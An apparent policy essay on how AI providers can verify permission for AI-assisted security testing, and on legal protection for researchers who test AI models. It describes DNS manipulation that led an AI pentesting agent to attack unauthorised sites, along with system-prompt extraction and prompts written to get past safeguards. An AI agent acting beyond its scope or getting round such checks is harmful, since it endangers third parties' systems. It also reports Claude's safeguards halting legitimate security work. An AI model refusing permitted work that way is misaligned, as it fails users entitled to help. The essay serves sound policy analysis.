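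In July 2026 a researcher, Richard Fan, showed that the ownership check could fail. According to IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), he manipulated DNS records to confuse the verification process, and the agent then targeted websites he did not control. IANS, a security advisory firm, recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action, and keeping the controls outside the model. Checking only at the start of a week-long test is too weak if the address can point somewhere else before the test ends.

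The consultant does not control his client's domain, but the client can add the code for him. This is better evidence than a letter because it shows that someone with access to the client's systems is cooperating. AWS also lets customers who have permission but cannot complete the check request manual verification. They must explain in writing why they are allowed to test the site, and AWS staff must judge that explanation much as they would without a technical check.

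### What a published invitation covers

Bug bounty pages are probably the most convenient evidence of permission, because the target's owner publishes them and they usually list what researchers may test. A provider can check whether the page lists the target without asking the user for anything. It should check again during a long test, because companies change their lists.

The page will not show whether the user is following the program's other rules, such as a limit on automated scanning. Some programs are open only to invited researchers, so an honest user may have permission that the provider cannot look up.

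A program's page may include both a general promise of safe harbor and a list of targets, and software could easily confuse the two. HackerOne offers companies a standard promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, with almost the same definition of good faith as the Justice Department's. New programs on its platform adopt this promise by default. Adopting it does not change a program's scope, so a safe harbor badge does not mean researchers may test every system the company owns.

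Many websites also publish a file called security.txt, which tells researchers where to report a flaw. The IETF's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that neither the presence nor the absence of this file grants or denies permission to test. The file may link to a disclosure policy that does grant permission, so a provider should read that policy instead.

Even as a contact notice, the file on a website covers only the address where it appears, not its parent domain or subdomains. It may be out of date, and an attacker who has taken over the site can rewrite it.

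### Signed agreements and professional credentials

A consultant's strongest evidence is often a contract, but outsiders can find it hard to judge. The two testers arrested at the Iowa courthouse had a signed contract, and six law enforcement officials had already told them they were free to go, according to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

The state officials who ordered the test later said they had not expected anyone to try to enter the building outside business hours. Tom McAndrew, whose company employed the testers, told KrebsOnSecurity that people had possibly "made decisions at levels they weren't really authorized to do". Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, suggested that testers ask beforehand whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. An AI provider could ask users the same question, but it would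 have to trust their answer. A provider that receives the testers' letter as an uploaded file knows less than the deputies, who had called the contacts.

Professional certificates and credits for past discoveries are easier to check, because the issuer or a public catalog can confirm them. Anthropic asks applicants to its access program to make sure the name on the evidence matches the person or organization applying. Such evidence helps establish who somebody is and what they can do, but it does not show that they are allowed to test a particular target.

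A recent prosecution shows that expertise is not a reliable sign of honesty. On April 30, 2026, a US court sentenced Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin to four years each in prison for their part in ransomware attacks on American companies. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, both men worked in cybersecurity, as did a third conspirator, Angelo Martino. Martino's job was to negotiate with ransomware gangs for their victims, but he gave the attackers the victims' confidential information. A check on professional background might well have approved all three men.

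OpenAI acknowledges the difference by telling Daybreak members that approval is not itself permission to test anyone's system. Identity checks are still useful, mainly for the conditions in the "later" class, because they make later sanctions more credible. Closing an account is a stronger sanction against someone who has shown a passport than against someone who can easily open another account under a new name. Evidence about the target helps the provider decide whether to help in the first place.

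### What a check can achieve

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10,000 requests for help with attacking a system, 100 of them malicious, and every user claims to have permission. The claim doesn't help the provider identify the malicious requests because attackers make it as often as everyone else, so a request that includes it still has a 1% chance of being malicious.

The provider then asks for evidence. Suppose 90% of honest users pass the check, and 5% of malicious ones do.

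| Group | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, each with a claim of permission | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Passed the check | 8,910 | 5 | About 0.06% |
| Turned away | 990 | 95 | About 9% |

The check cuts the malicious share by a factor of about 18. It also turns away 990 honest users, roughly ten for every attacker it stops. Failing the check is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a provider that closed every failing account would mostly punish honest users.

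The benefit depends heavily on how few attackers pass. If forged letters got half of them through, 50 malicious requests would pass, and the malicious share would fall only from 1% to about 0.56%, a rather small improvement for the same 990 refusals.

Those 990 people would not be a random tenth of the honest users. A bank's security team can produce certificates, contracts and a registration number. The people who fail are more likely to be:

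- students and hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them
- bounty hunters in private programs whose rules forbid them to share the invitation
- owners of secondhand devices who have no receipt
- consultants with confidential contracts
- staff at a small company that has just suffered a break-in, who need help that night

Slow review is a problem for the last group. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its Red Team tier within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews.

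Some of these users will go elsewhere. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with an open-weight model. This is one person's experience, but his blog post drew more than 500 votes on the forum Hacker News. If an attacker makes the same switch, the provider loses its chance to watch for misuse, so even the 95 correct refusals may prevent less harm than expected.

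A provider can turn away fewer honest users by checking fewer requests. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests involve live systems that may belong to someone else, and these include 80 of the 100 malicious ones. If the provider asks for evidence only for those 2,000, it turns away 192 honest users instead of 990. But it helps with 24 malicious requests instead of 5, because 4 pass the check and 20 are never checked.

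Whether that is a good trade depends on what help the 20 unchecked users get. The trade looks reasonable for most security work but doubtful for the most severe techniques. Helping someone find flaws in a program on their own laptop is less dangerous than giving them a working attack on a named hospital, though a flaw in a widely used program could still hurt many people.

### A model clause

A usage policy could treat each class of criterion differently. A short clause might read:

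1. Limits the provider enforces. The model will not destroy other people's data, spread malicious code to their systems or knock out a service they rely on. When the model acts as an agent, it needs a written scope and stops if a target is not clearly within it.
2. Evidence the user provides. Before the model attacks a live system that may belong to someone else, the user must show that they control the system, or that its owner has invited or authorized the test. Proof of the user's identity or skill is not enough.
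3. Statements the provider records. For a device in the user's possession, or software running on the user's own equipment, the user states how they got it, what the work is for and how they will avoid harm. The provider asks for evidence only if something contradicts the statement.
4. Conduct the provider sanctions afterwards. Users must not use findings for theft, extortion or unauthorized access, and must follow the reporting and data rules of any program they work under. The provider may warn a user, or restrict or close the account, if it learns of a breach or of false evidence. An honest mistake about permission or an unrelated law is not enough to close an account.

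Anthropic already reserves the right to impose the sanctions in part 4. The last sentence of that part follows the Copyright Office's decision to drop its "any applicable law" condition.

Part 2 will be the hardest to apply, because the provider has to decide which systems "may belong to someone else". Four cases illustrate the difficulties.

#### A user's own router

The engineer uploads the software from a router she bought and asks the model to look for a way past the login. Part 3 applies, so she says where she bought the router and that she is working offline, the provider records this, and the model helps. A receipt would add little, since an attacker can buy the same router.

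If she asks an agent to attack the router over Wi-Fi, part 2 applies, because the router might be her neighbor's. The network address doesn't show whose router it is, because millions of home routers use the same few addresses. But the provider could borrow the idea behind domain checks and ask her to change the network's name to a random word. The owner can do this in a minute, even if she has lost the password and must press the reset button first, but a person parked outside a stranger's house normally can't.

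This proves that she controls one router, but an exploit may work on every router of that model, and the provider cannot check beforehand where she will use it. The provider can reduce the risk by first offering a minimal demonstration, which is often enough to convince the manufacturer, and by relying on part 4 if she misuses the result. Some risk remains, and a provider that will not accept it cannot let owners test their own devices properly.

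#### A bounty target just outside scope

A bug bounty program's page lists only shop.example.com as in scope. A researcher finds a flaw there and notices that pay.example.com seems to have the same one. The provider can read the page and see that her permission doesn't cover pay.example.com, so the model should not attack that site.

The model can still help her report the first flaw and write to the company about the second. HackerOne advises researchers to clarify borderline conduct before going ahead. If the company adds the payment site to its list, she passes the check.

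Federal prosecutors might decline to charge the researcher for a careful test of the payment site, so the clause is stricter than their policy. That seems fair here because the company has shown that it answers researchers, and waiting for a reply is a small burden. The rule is even more important for an AI agent, which could follow links from one site to the next far faster than she could ask about them.

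#### A device whose maker has closed

The engineer also owns a home security camera whose maker has gone out of business, so nobody is left to authorize a test or receive a report. A rule that required the maker's consent would permanently rule out testing the camera, even though only its owners are left to look for flaws. Under part 3, her statement is enough for work on her own camera, and roughly the same is true under the copyright exemption.

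The maker's old web address is a harder case because cameras in strangers' homes may still connect to it. If the registration has lapsed, the researcher can buy the address and honestly pass a domain check, but the owners of those cameras have not consented. The provider should treat the check as covering only her server, and the agent's written scope should name her camera and exclude everyone else's.

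Part 4 doesn't require her to notify a company that no longer exists. She may decide to publish, since a warning is the only protection the other owners will get. But she should be more careful than usual with exploit code, because without a fix it will work for as long as people use the cameras.

#### Open-source code

A student downloads an open-source web server, runs a copy on his laptop and asks the model to find flaws in it. The license lets anyone read and run the code, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Under Part 3, he would give a sentence or two, and the model should then help him find a flaw, confirm it on his own copy and write a fix. The engineer in Cornelißen's account could have finished his work under this rule.

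Current practice is more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Some caution is legitimate, since a flaw in a popular web server may expose thousands of sites. But attackers can also download the server's code and search it with open-weight models, without anyone's approval. Refusing requests like the student's mostly slows down people who would report the flaws they find.

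If he asks the model to try the exploit on a live website that runs the same software, part 2 applies and he needs that site's permission. If he asks an agent to slip malicious code into the project itself, part 1 rules it out.

### Privacy, exclusion and false documents

Critics of such a clause could fairly object that the evidence is often more sensitive than the request. A testing contract may name the client, its weakest systems and the dates of the test. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in exchange for access to the models without their filters.

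A provider can reduce how much private information users give up. It can check a domain code or a public bounty page without learning anything about the contract. When it needs a document, it can record the date the user passed the check and then delete the file. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organizations store their data in cloud infrastructure they control. But comparing an agent's commands with the scope requires a record of those commands, so users who cannot accept any monitoring will need to run a model themselves.

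Independent researchers have reason to fear any new check, since existing checks often favor companies. Part 2 should treat them better than a credentials test does, because it doesn't require an employer or a certificate. A student can put a code on her own website, and an amateur can point to a bounty page as easily as a large firm can.

The clause would still leave out some independent researchers, such as the hunter with a confidential invitation. They need to be able to appeal to a person, as AWS's customers can. Manual reviews are slow and expensive, so a provider will be tempted to reserve them for its largest customers. A fairer rule would prioritize people whose evidence can't be checked automatically.

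False documents are the most serious weakness. Anthropic forbids users to create falsified documents or misrepresent their professional credentials, but that rule will not deter someone willing to extort a hospital. A forged letter is easy to make, and AI has made it easier. The provider should contact the client through details it found independently, never through the phone number in the letter. Domain codes and grants signed by the client are better still, because an attacker cannot produce them by editing a file.

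A provider can also leave the checking to firms that know the client. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which security companies agree on the boundaries of each test with their customers. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include identity checks, logging and human oversight. A partner that has worked with a bank for years is much harder to fool with a fake letter than a provider that has never spoken to the bank. But the named partners include Accenture, IBM and KPMG, so the program does little for a consultant who works alone.

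If a false letter gets through, the provider can still watch what the agent does. An attacker with a forged letter from an online shop can pass for a tester while the agent looks for a way in. A tester might then open one or two customer records to prove the flaw, but would have little reason to copy the whole database. If the agent starts copying it, the provider can stop the agent without first working out whether the letter was genuine.

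## Who may test the AI model itself?

When someone wants to test the provider's own model, the provider already has most of the information that is hard to get about other targets. It operates the system, it has records of whether it gave permission, and the whole test passes through its servers. The problem is that the provider has a conflict of interest, because it decides who may look for evidence that its own product is biased or unsafe.

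Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot gives worse mortgage advice to people whose names suggest they are Black. She opens an account and sends thousands of questions that differ only in the name. She also tests whether she can get the model to write racist abuse that its safeguards should block. The provider can close her account if it objects to the number of questions, the attempt to get around its safeguards, or the bad publicity.

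The copyright exemption for security research lets people test a device they have lawfully acquired, even if the manufacturer objects. Users can't acquire a hosted chatbot, so researchers need the exemption's other route, permission from the owner or operator, which is the company they want to scrutinize. They can run open-weight models on their own computers, but they learn little that way about the filters and hidden instructions that a company adds to its hosted service.

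### What researchers asked for in 2024

The U.S. Copyright Office considered this problem in its 2024 rulemaking. According to its recommendation, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would have let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases" and share their results and methods.

HackerOne supported the petition but wanted it to cover other harmful outputs. It feared that courts would not apply the existing security research exemption to work on bias, which it said might uncover, for example, discrimination in housing and lending. HackerOne also pointed out that a model's owner may invite researchers to test it while other companies that run copies of the model do not.

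The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on laws affecting security research, drafted most of the proposed text. The Council copied the structure of the security research exemption, including its conditions on devices and permission, but replaced security flaws with "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". It first called research into these problems "alignment" research. It switched to "trustworthiness" after a group of academics, including researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, said the new term was more common and more broadly defined.

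The Council and the academics said researchers faced three obstacles: account requirements, limits on how many requests a user may send, and safeguards that stop a model from giving certain answers. Researchers also feared lawsuits and account suspensions they could not appeal. The academics added that the risk of suspension alone could deter people who need the same accounts for other work.

The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that independent testing "will likely be essential to ensuring the integrity and safety of AI systems". NTIA quoted the letter in a submission that the Office published. The section expressly included research into biased outputs and compared the role of that research to that of security research. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of AI research that goes beyond security.

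The opponents were mostly copyright owners and companies that license copy protection. No AI provider filed an opposition in its own name. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, worried that the exemption would cover any disc player or television with an AI feature. ACT, the app developers' group, said the proposal had no clear limits and could damage "all software markets".

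Joint Creators II, whose members represent film studios, record labels, game companies and news publishers, made a stronger objection, that the supporters had not identified any lock researchers needed to break. It said the providers' terms of service were stopping researchers, and its representative told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers" who break those terms. It also thought an exemption was premature while Congress and federal agencies were still working on rules for AI.

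### Why the Register refused

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. The Register stressed that refusing a request was not a judgment on the merits of the activity. She called this research "socially important" and thought it was probably lawful under copyright law. In her view, if it involved any copying that would otherwise infringe, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers.

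Before analyzing the request, she narrowed it to generative AI that companies offer as an online service. The supporters' evidence almost entirely concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator. They had cited studies of open-weight models, but none that section 1201 had hindered. According to one paper they submitted, independent researchers concentrated on Meta's models because they could download and test them without risking an account.

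She also noticed a problem with the permission condition that the Council had copied. The condition made sense for a building's controls, where the owner's consent can override the software vendor's objections. For a hosted model, it would have protected only researchers who had the provider's permission and therefore did not need an exemption. The supporters' evidence concerned researchers without that permission.

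The supporters then had to show that section 1201 itself hindered the research. The Register found that the section probably did not apply to any of the conduct they described.

| Obstacle | What researchers did | Why section 1201 probably did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Opened a new account after a ban, or used an account in ways the terms forbid | A login is an access control, but entering a valid password does not bypass it |
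| Rate limit, a cap on requests in a given period | Spaced out their requests, or connected from other network addresses | Users comply with a cap by holding back, not by supplying something that gives them access |
| Safeguards on the model's answers | Wrote prompts meant to produce answers the model should withhold, or trained the model further | Users do not have to get past these safeguards to reach the service, and the service processes such prompts like any others |

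Most federal trial courts have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use it. The Register agreed, but said that hacking the login system itself could be circumvention. For rate limits, she cited a case in which a coupon website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet companies. The court found that the block did not effectively control access, because people could still reach the site through other companies.

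The Register's reasoning on safeguards matters most for AI research. She described three kinds: separate filters on requests and answers, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. In her view, none of them works like a lock, because people can use the service in countless ways without supplying a key. If a researcher gets an answer that the provider wanted to block, any penalty comes from how the provider interprets its own terms. The Register limited these findings to the evidence before her, and a court could disagree.

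The Register's conclusions are still useful to researchers, because a provider that threatened to sue the mortgage researcher under section 1201 would have to explain why the Register was wrong. One reason she gave against granting the exemption was that the conduct was probably lawful already, so exempting it might lead people to infer that similar conduct outside the exemption was illegal.

But the findings cover only section 1201. The Register wrote of opening new accounts after a ban that "this is not an approval of this conduct". The provider could sue for breach of contract, and the user may also face a risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, a user is unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked permission, so a clear enough ban could make it a crime to return under a new name. The department's instruction to decline good-faith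 cases might not help the mortgage researcher, because it covers research into security flaws, and a biased answer is not clearly a security flaw.

### Evidence that bans hinder research

The supporters did prove that providers' control over accounts can hinder research. In one study, researchers left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts to get past its safeguards led to account suspension. They ran only a smaller test on it.

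In another case, Reid Southen investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copies existing pictures. After he reported his first results, Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning to its terms about "legal action" against people who use the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project. Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees.

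The Register accepted that account controls had hindered both projects but found no sign that section 1201 had. The researchers who tested Ernie had not said they would have bypassed Baidu's controls if the law had allowed it, and they had tried attacks on OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Midjourney had not threatened Southen with a section 1201 claim, and he had finished his work. Several other studies had also tested leading chatbots without apparent difficulty.

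The Register was less persuaded by the evidence about the harm from bans. Some of the academics had written that lost subscription fees could soon reach hundreds of dollars and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts. She replied that they had cited nothing to support this and had not compared the cost with a typical research budget. That seems a little unfair to independent researchers, who may have no budget. But better figures would only have shown how much harm the bans did, and an exemption could not have stopped providers from banning people.

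Her objection to the claim that fear of lawsuits was deterring research is stronger. Supporters did not have to produce a threatening letter from a company, but they could not name one project abandoned because of section 1201. Studies that people never start are hard to document, and researchers may not want to say publicly what they were afraid to do. Still, several security researchers testified in the 2015 round about work they had avoided, so such evidence can be found.

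### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA agreed that opening new accounts and avoiding rate limits did not breach section 1201, but it disagreed about using prompts to extract a model's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions from the provider, and many providers train their models not to reveal it. NTIA thought that a researcher who extracted it with a prompt would be circumventing an access control. The Register replied that the prompts described in the evidence were unlikely to involve circumvention.

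NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' fear of the law. It cited an open letter in which more than 350 academics warned that the risk of suspension and "legal reprisal" was discouraging independent evaluation. Opponents had argued that section 1201 makes no difference if a contract already forbids the research. NTIA answered that the penalty for breaking a user agreement may be lower than the one under section 1201, so a researcher might risk the first but not the second. This is a good answer in principle, but it matters only if section 1201 applies, and NTIA doubted that it applied to most of the conduct.

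NTIA therefore recommended that the Office grant an exemption if it found that the law applied to any of the research, and otherwise state clearly that the law did not apply. Its proposed definition kept the three elements of good-faith security research but replaced security with the AI system's trustworthiness. NTIA dropped the device and permission conditions because most of the research lacked the operator's consent.

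The Register had "significant reservations" about dropping them. Earlier exemptions covered devices and works that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully access, whereas this one would cover other companies' servers that researchers had no legal right to use. She also mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of answering many requests, which might make it harder for providers to offer free or cheap services. She did not have to decide the point, because she had already found that section 1201 was not the obstacle.

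As a fallback, NTIA asked her to read the existing security research exemption as covering some of this work, arguing that a discriminatory output could itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and the evidence might not have been sufficient. Even if she had agreed, the exemption would still have required permission from the owner or operator, so the mortgage researcher would have gained little.

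### The 2027 proceeding

The Register invited researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering them, and suggested that Congress might want to act. The deadline for proposing new exemptions in the current round was August 24, 2026. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had grouped the proposals into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding names only Class 8, on software repair, and does not indicate whether any of the others concerns AI research.

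If one does, its supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. If none does, researchers will have to wait for the next round, which would normally produce exemptions in 2030. Renewing the existing security research exemption will not settle whether bias counts as a security flaw.

### Promises from the providers

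A legal exemption can defeat a lawsuit but cannot reopen an account. Shayne Longpre and more than 20 co-authors addressed both problems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the supporters submitted to the Copyright Office. They asked providers for two commitments:

- A legal safe harbor. The provider promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws.
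- A technical safe harbor. The provider promises not to suspend accounts for such research. To limit favoritism, independent reviewers could decide which researchers qualify, or the provider could at least offer a transparent appeal.

The paper explained that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions", and the Register quoted this passage as a reason to refuse the exemption. She was probably right to do so, because the passage does not help show that copyright law was the barrier. It does support asking providers to commit to not suspending researchers' accounts.

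*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a different group of co-authors, addresses what happens after someone finds a flaw in an AI system. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, broader disclosure programs with legal protection for researchers, and a shared center to pass reports to every company affected. A flaw in one company's model often exists in others' too, so a researcher who reports it only to the first company may leave many users exposed. The mortgage researcher may not even know where to send her findings, because a company's security team may not regard biased advice as its responsibility.

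HackerOne has published two safe harbor statements that companies can adopt, one for security research and, since January 2026, another for AI research. The AI statement fills the gap HackerOne had described to the Copyright Office. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, promises not to take legal action over that testing, and makes limited exceptions to terms of service that would otherwise forbid it.

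Companies choose whether to adopt the new statement, and it covers only systems they own or control. A promise from a model's developer does not bind another company that runs a copy, so the statement does not solve the problem HackerOne raised in 2024. The exceptions to the terms of service also help with suspensions, since they remove the usual reason for closing an account. But they protect researchers less than a direct promise to keep the account open, particularly if the company decides the research was not in good faith.

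OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, is narrower. It pays for reports of safety and misuse problems that would not count as ordinary security flaws, such as ways for outsiders to manipulate an AI agent into harmful actions. It excludes general attempts to get a model to break its content rules, and it probably excludes the mortgage study too. Like any company with a bug bounty, OpenAI decides what the program covers, and the subjects it leaves out may be the ones on which critics most want independent evidence.

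Anthropic's usage policy bars people from intentionally bypassing guardrails in Anthropic's products to obtain harmful outputs, unless the company has authorized it beforehand. The policy also exempts security research, but only with the system owner's permission, which for Claude means Anthropic's. The mortgage researcher could send Claude her paired questions, since this doesn't bypass any guardrails. She would need Anthropic's approval before trying to make Claude write racist abuse.

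| Arrangement | Who judges good faith | Protection from lawsuits | Protection from account suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption requested in 2024 | A court | Only from section 1201 claims | None |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | For access, independent reviewers or the provider with an appeal | Yes, from the provider | Yes |
| HackerOne's AI statement | The company that adopts it, unless the dispute reaches court | Yes, from that company | Partial, through exceptions to its terms |
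| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI | Limited to work the program allows | Limited to work the program allows |
| Anthropic's rule | Anthropic, in advance | Depends on what it authorizes | Depends on what it authorizes |

Only the proposal by Longpre and colleagues would let someone outside the company decide who keeps access. A court can enforce a promise not to sue, but a researcher who loses her account halfway through a study needs a decision within days, because the provider might replace the model before a court rules.

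### Is prior permission reasonable?

Providers have good reasons to want researchers to ask first. They own the servers and pay for every answer, so large tests can be expensive. Attackers also pose as researchers, and a safeguard that anyone could bypass by claiming to study it would stop very few people. Prior permission lets the provider identify the researcher's account, agree on which subjects she may test, and arrange to learn of serious problems before the public does.

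Researchers reply that a company can use the same power to avoid criticism. It can reject applicants who have embarrassed it before, or demand control over what they publish. Security researchers raised the same worry about manufacturers in the 2015 copyright proceeding. The open letter that NTIA cited called independent evaluation "necessary for public awareness, transparency, and accountability", but a study provides little of these if the company can veto it.

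Researchers with permission still depend on the provider in other ways. The academics told the Copyright Office that companies change models during a test without documenting it, withdraw technical data that researchers used to receive, and do not always disclose which model a product uses. A change halfway through the mortgage study could make its results meaningless, even if the provider did not intend to interfere.

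The argument about cost is fairly easy to answer, since researchers can pay for what they use. Southen had paid Midjourney when it banned him. The argument about attackers is stronger, but its strength depends on what the researcher is trying to obtain. Instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, so a provider can reasonably insist on approving such tests in advance and keeping the results confidential. Biased mortgage advice is dangerous mainly to the customers who receive it, and a researcher can obtain it by asking ordinary questions, so the provider has little reason to require approval beyond wanting to know about the study.

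Attempts to make the model write racist abuse fall in between. The abuse is unpleasant but easy to find elsewhere, whereas the method might also work on more dangerous subjects. In the studies submitted to the Copyright Office, researchers limited this risk when they published by adding warnings, showing only a few examples, or shortening or omitting harmful answers. A provider could require precautions like these without deciding beforehand who may do the research.

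The provider also has to act before it knows whether a test is in good faith, and it may need to suspend an account within minutes if the activity looks like an attack. A quick review by someone outside the company would reduce the conflict of interest and still let the provider suspend accounts immediately. The reviewer could read the stored conversations and the researcher's plan, and restore her access if the work was in good faith. Judging such a test is much easier than judging a test of a stranger's website, because the provider's own records contain nearly all the evidence.
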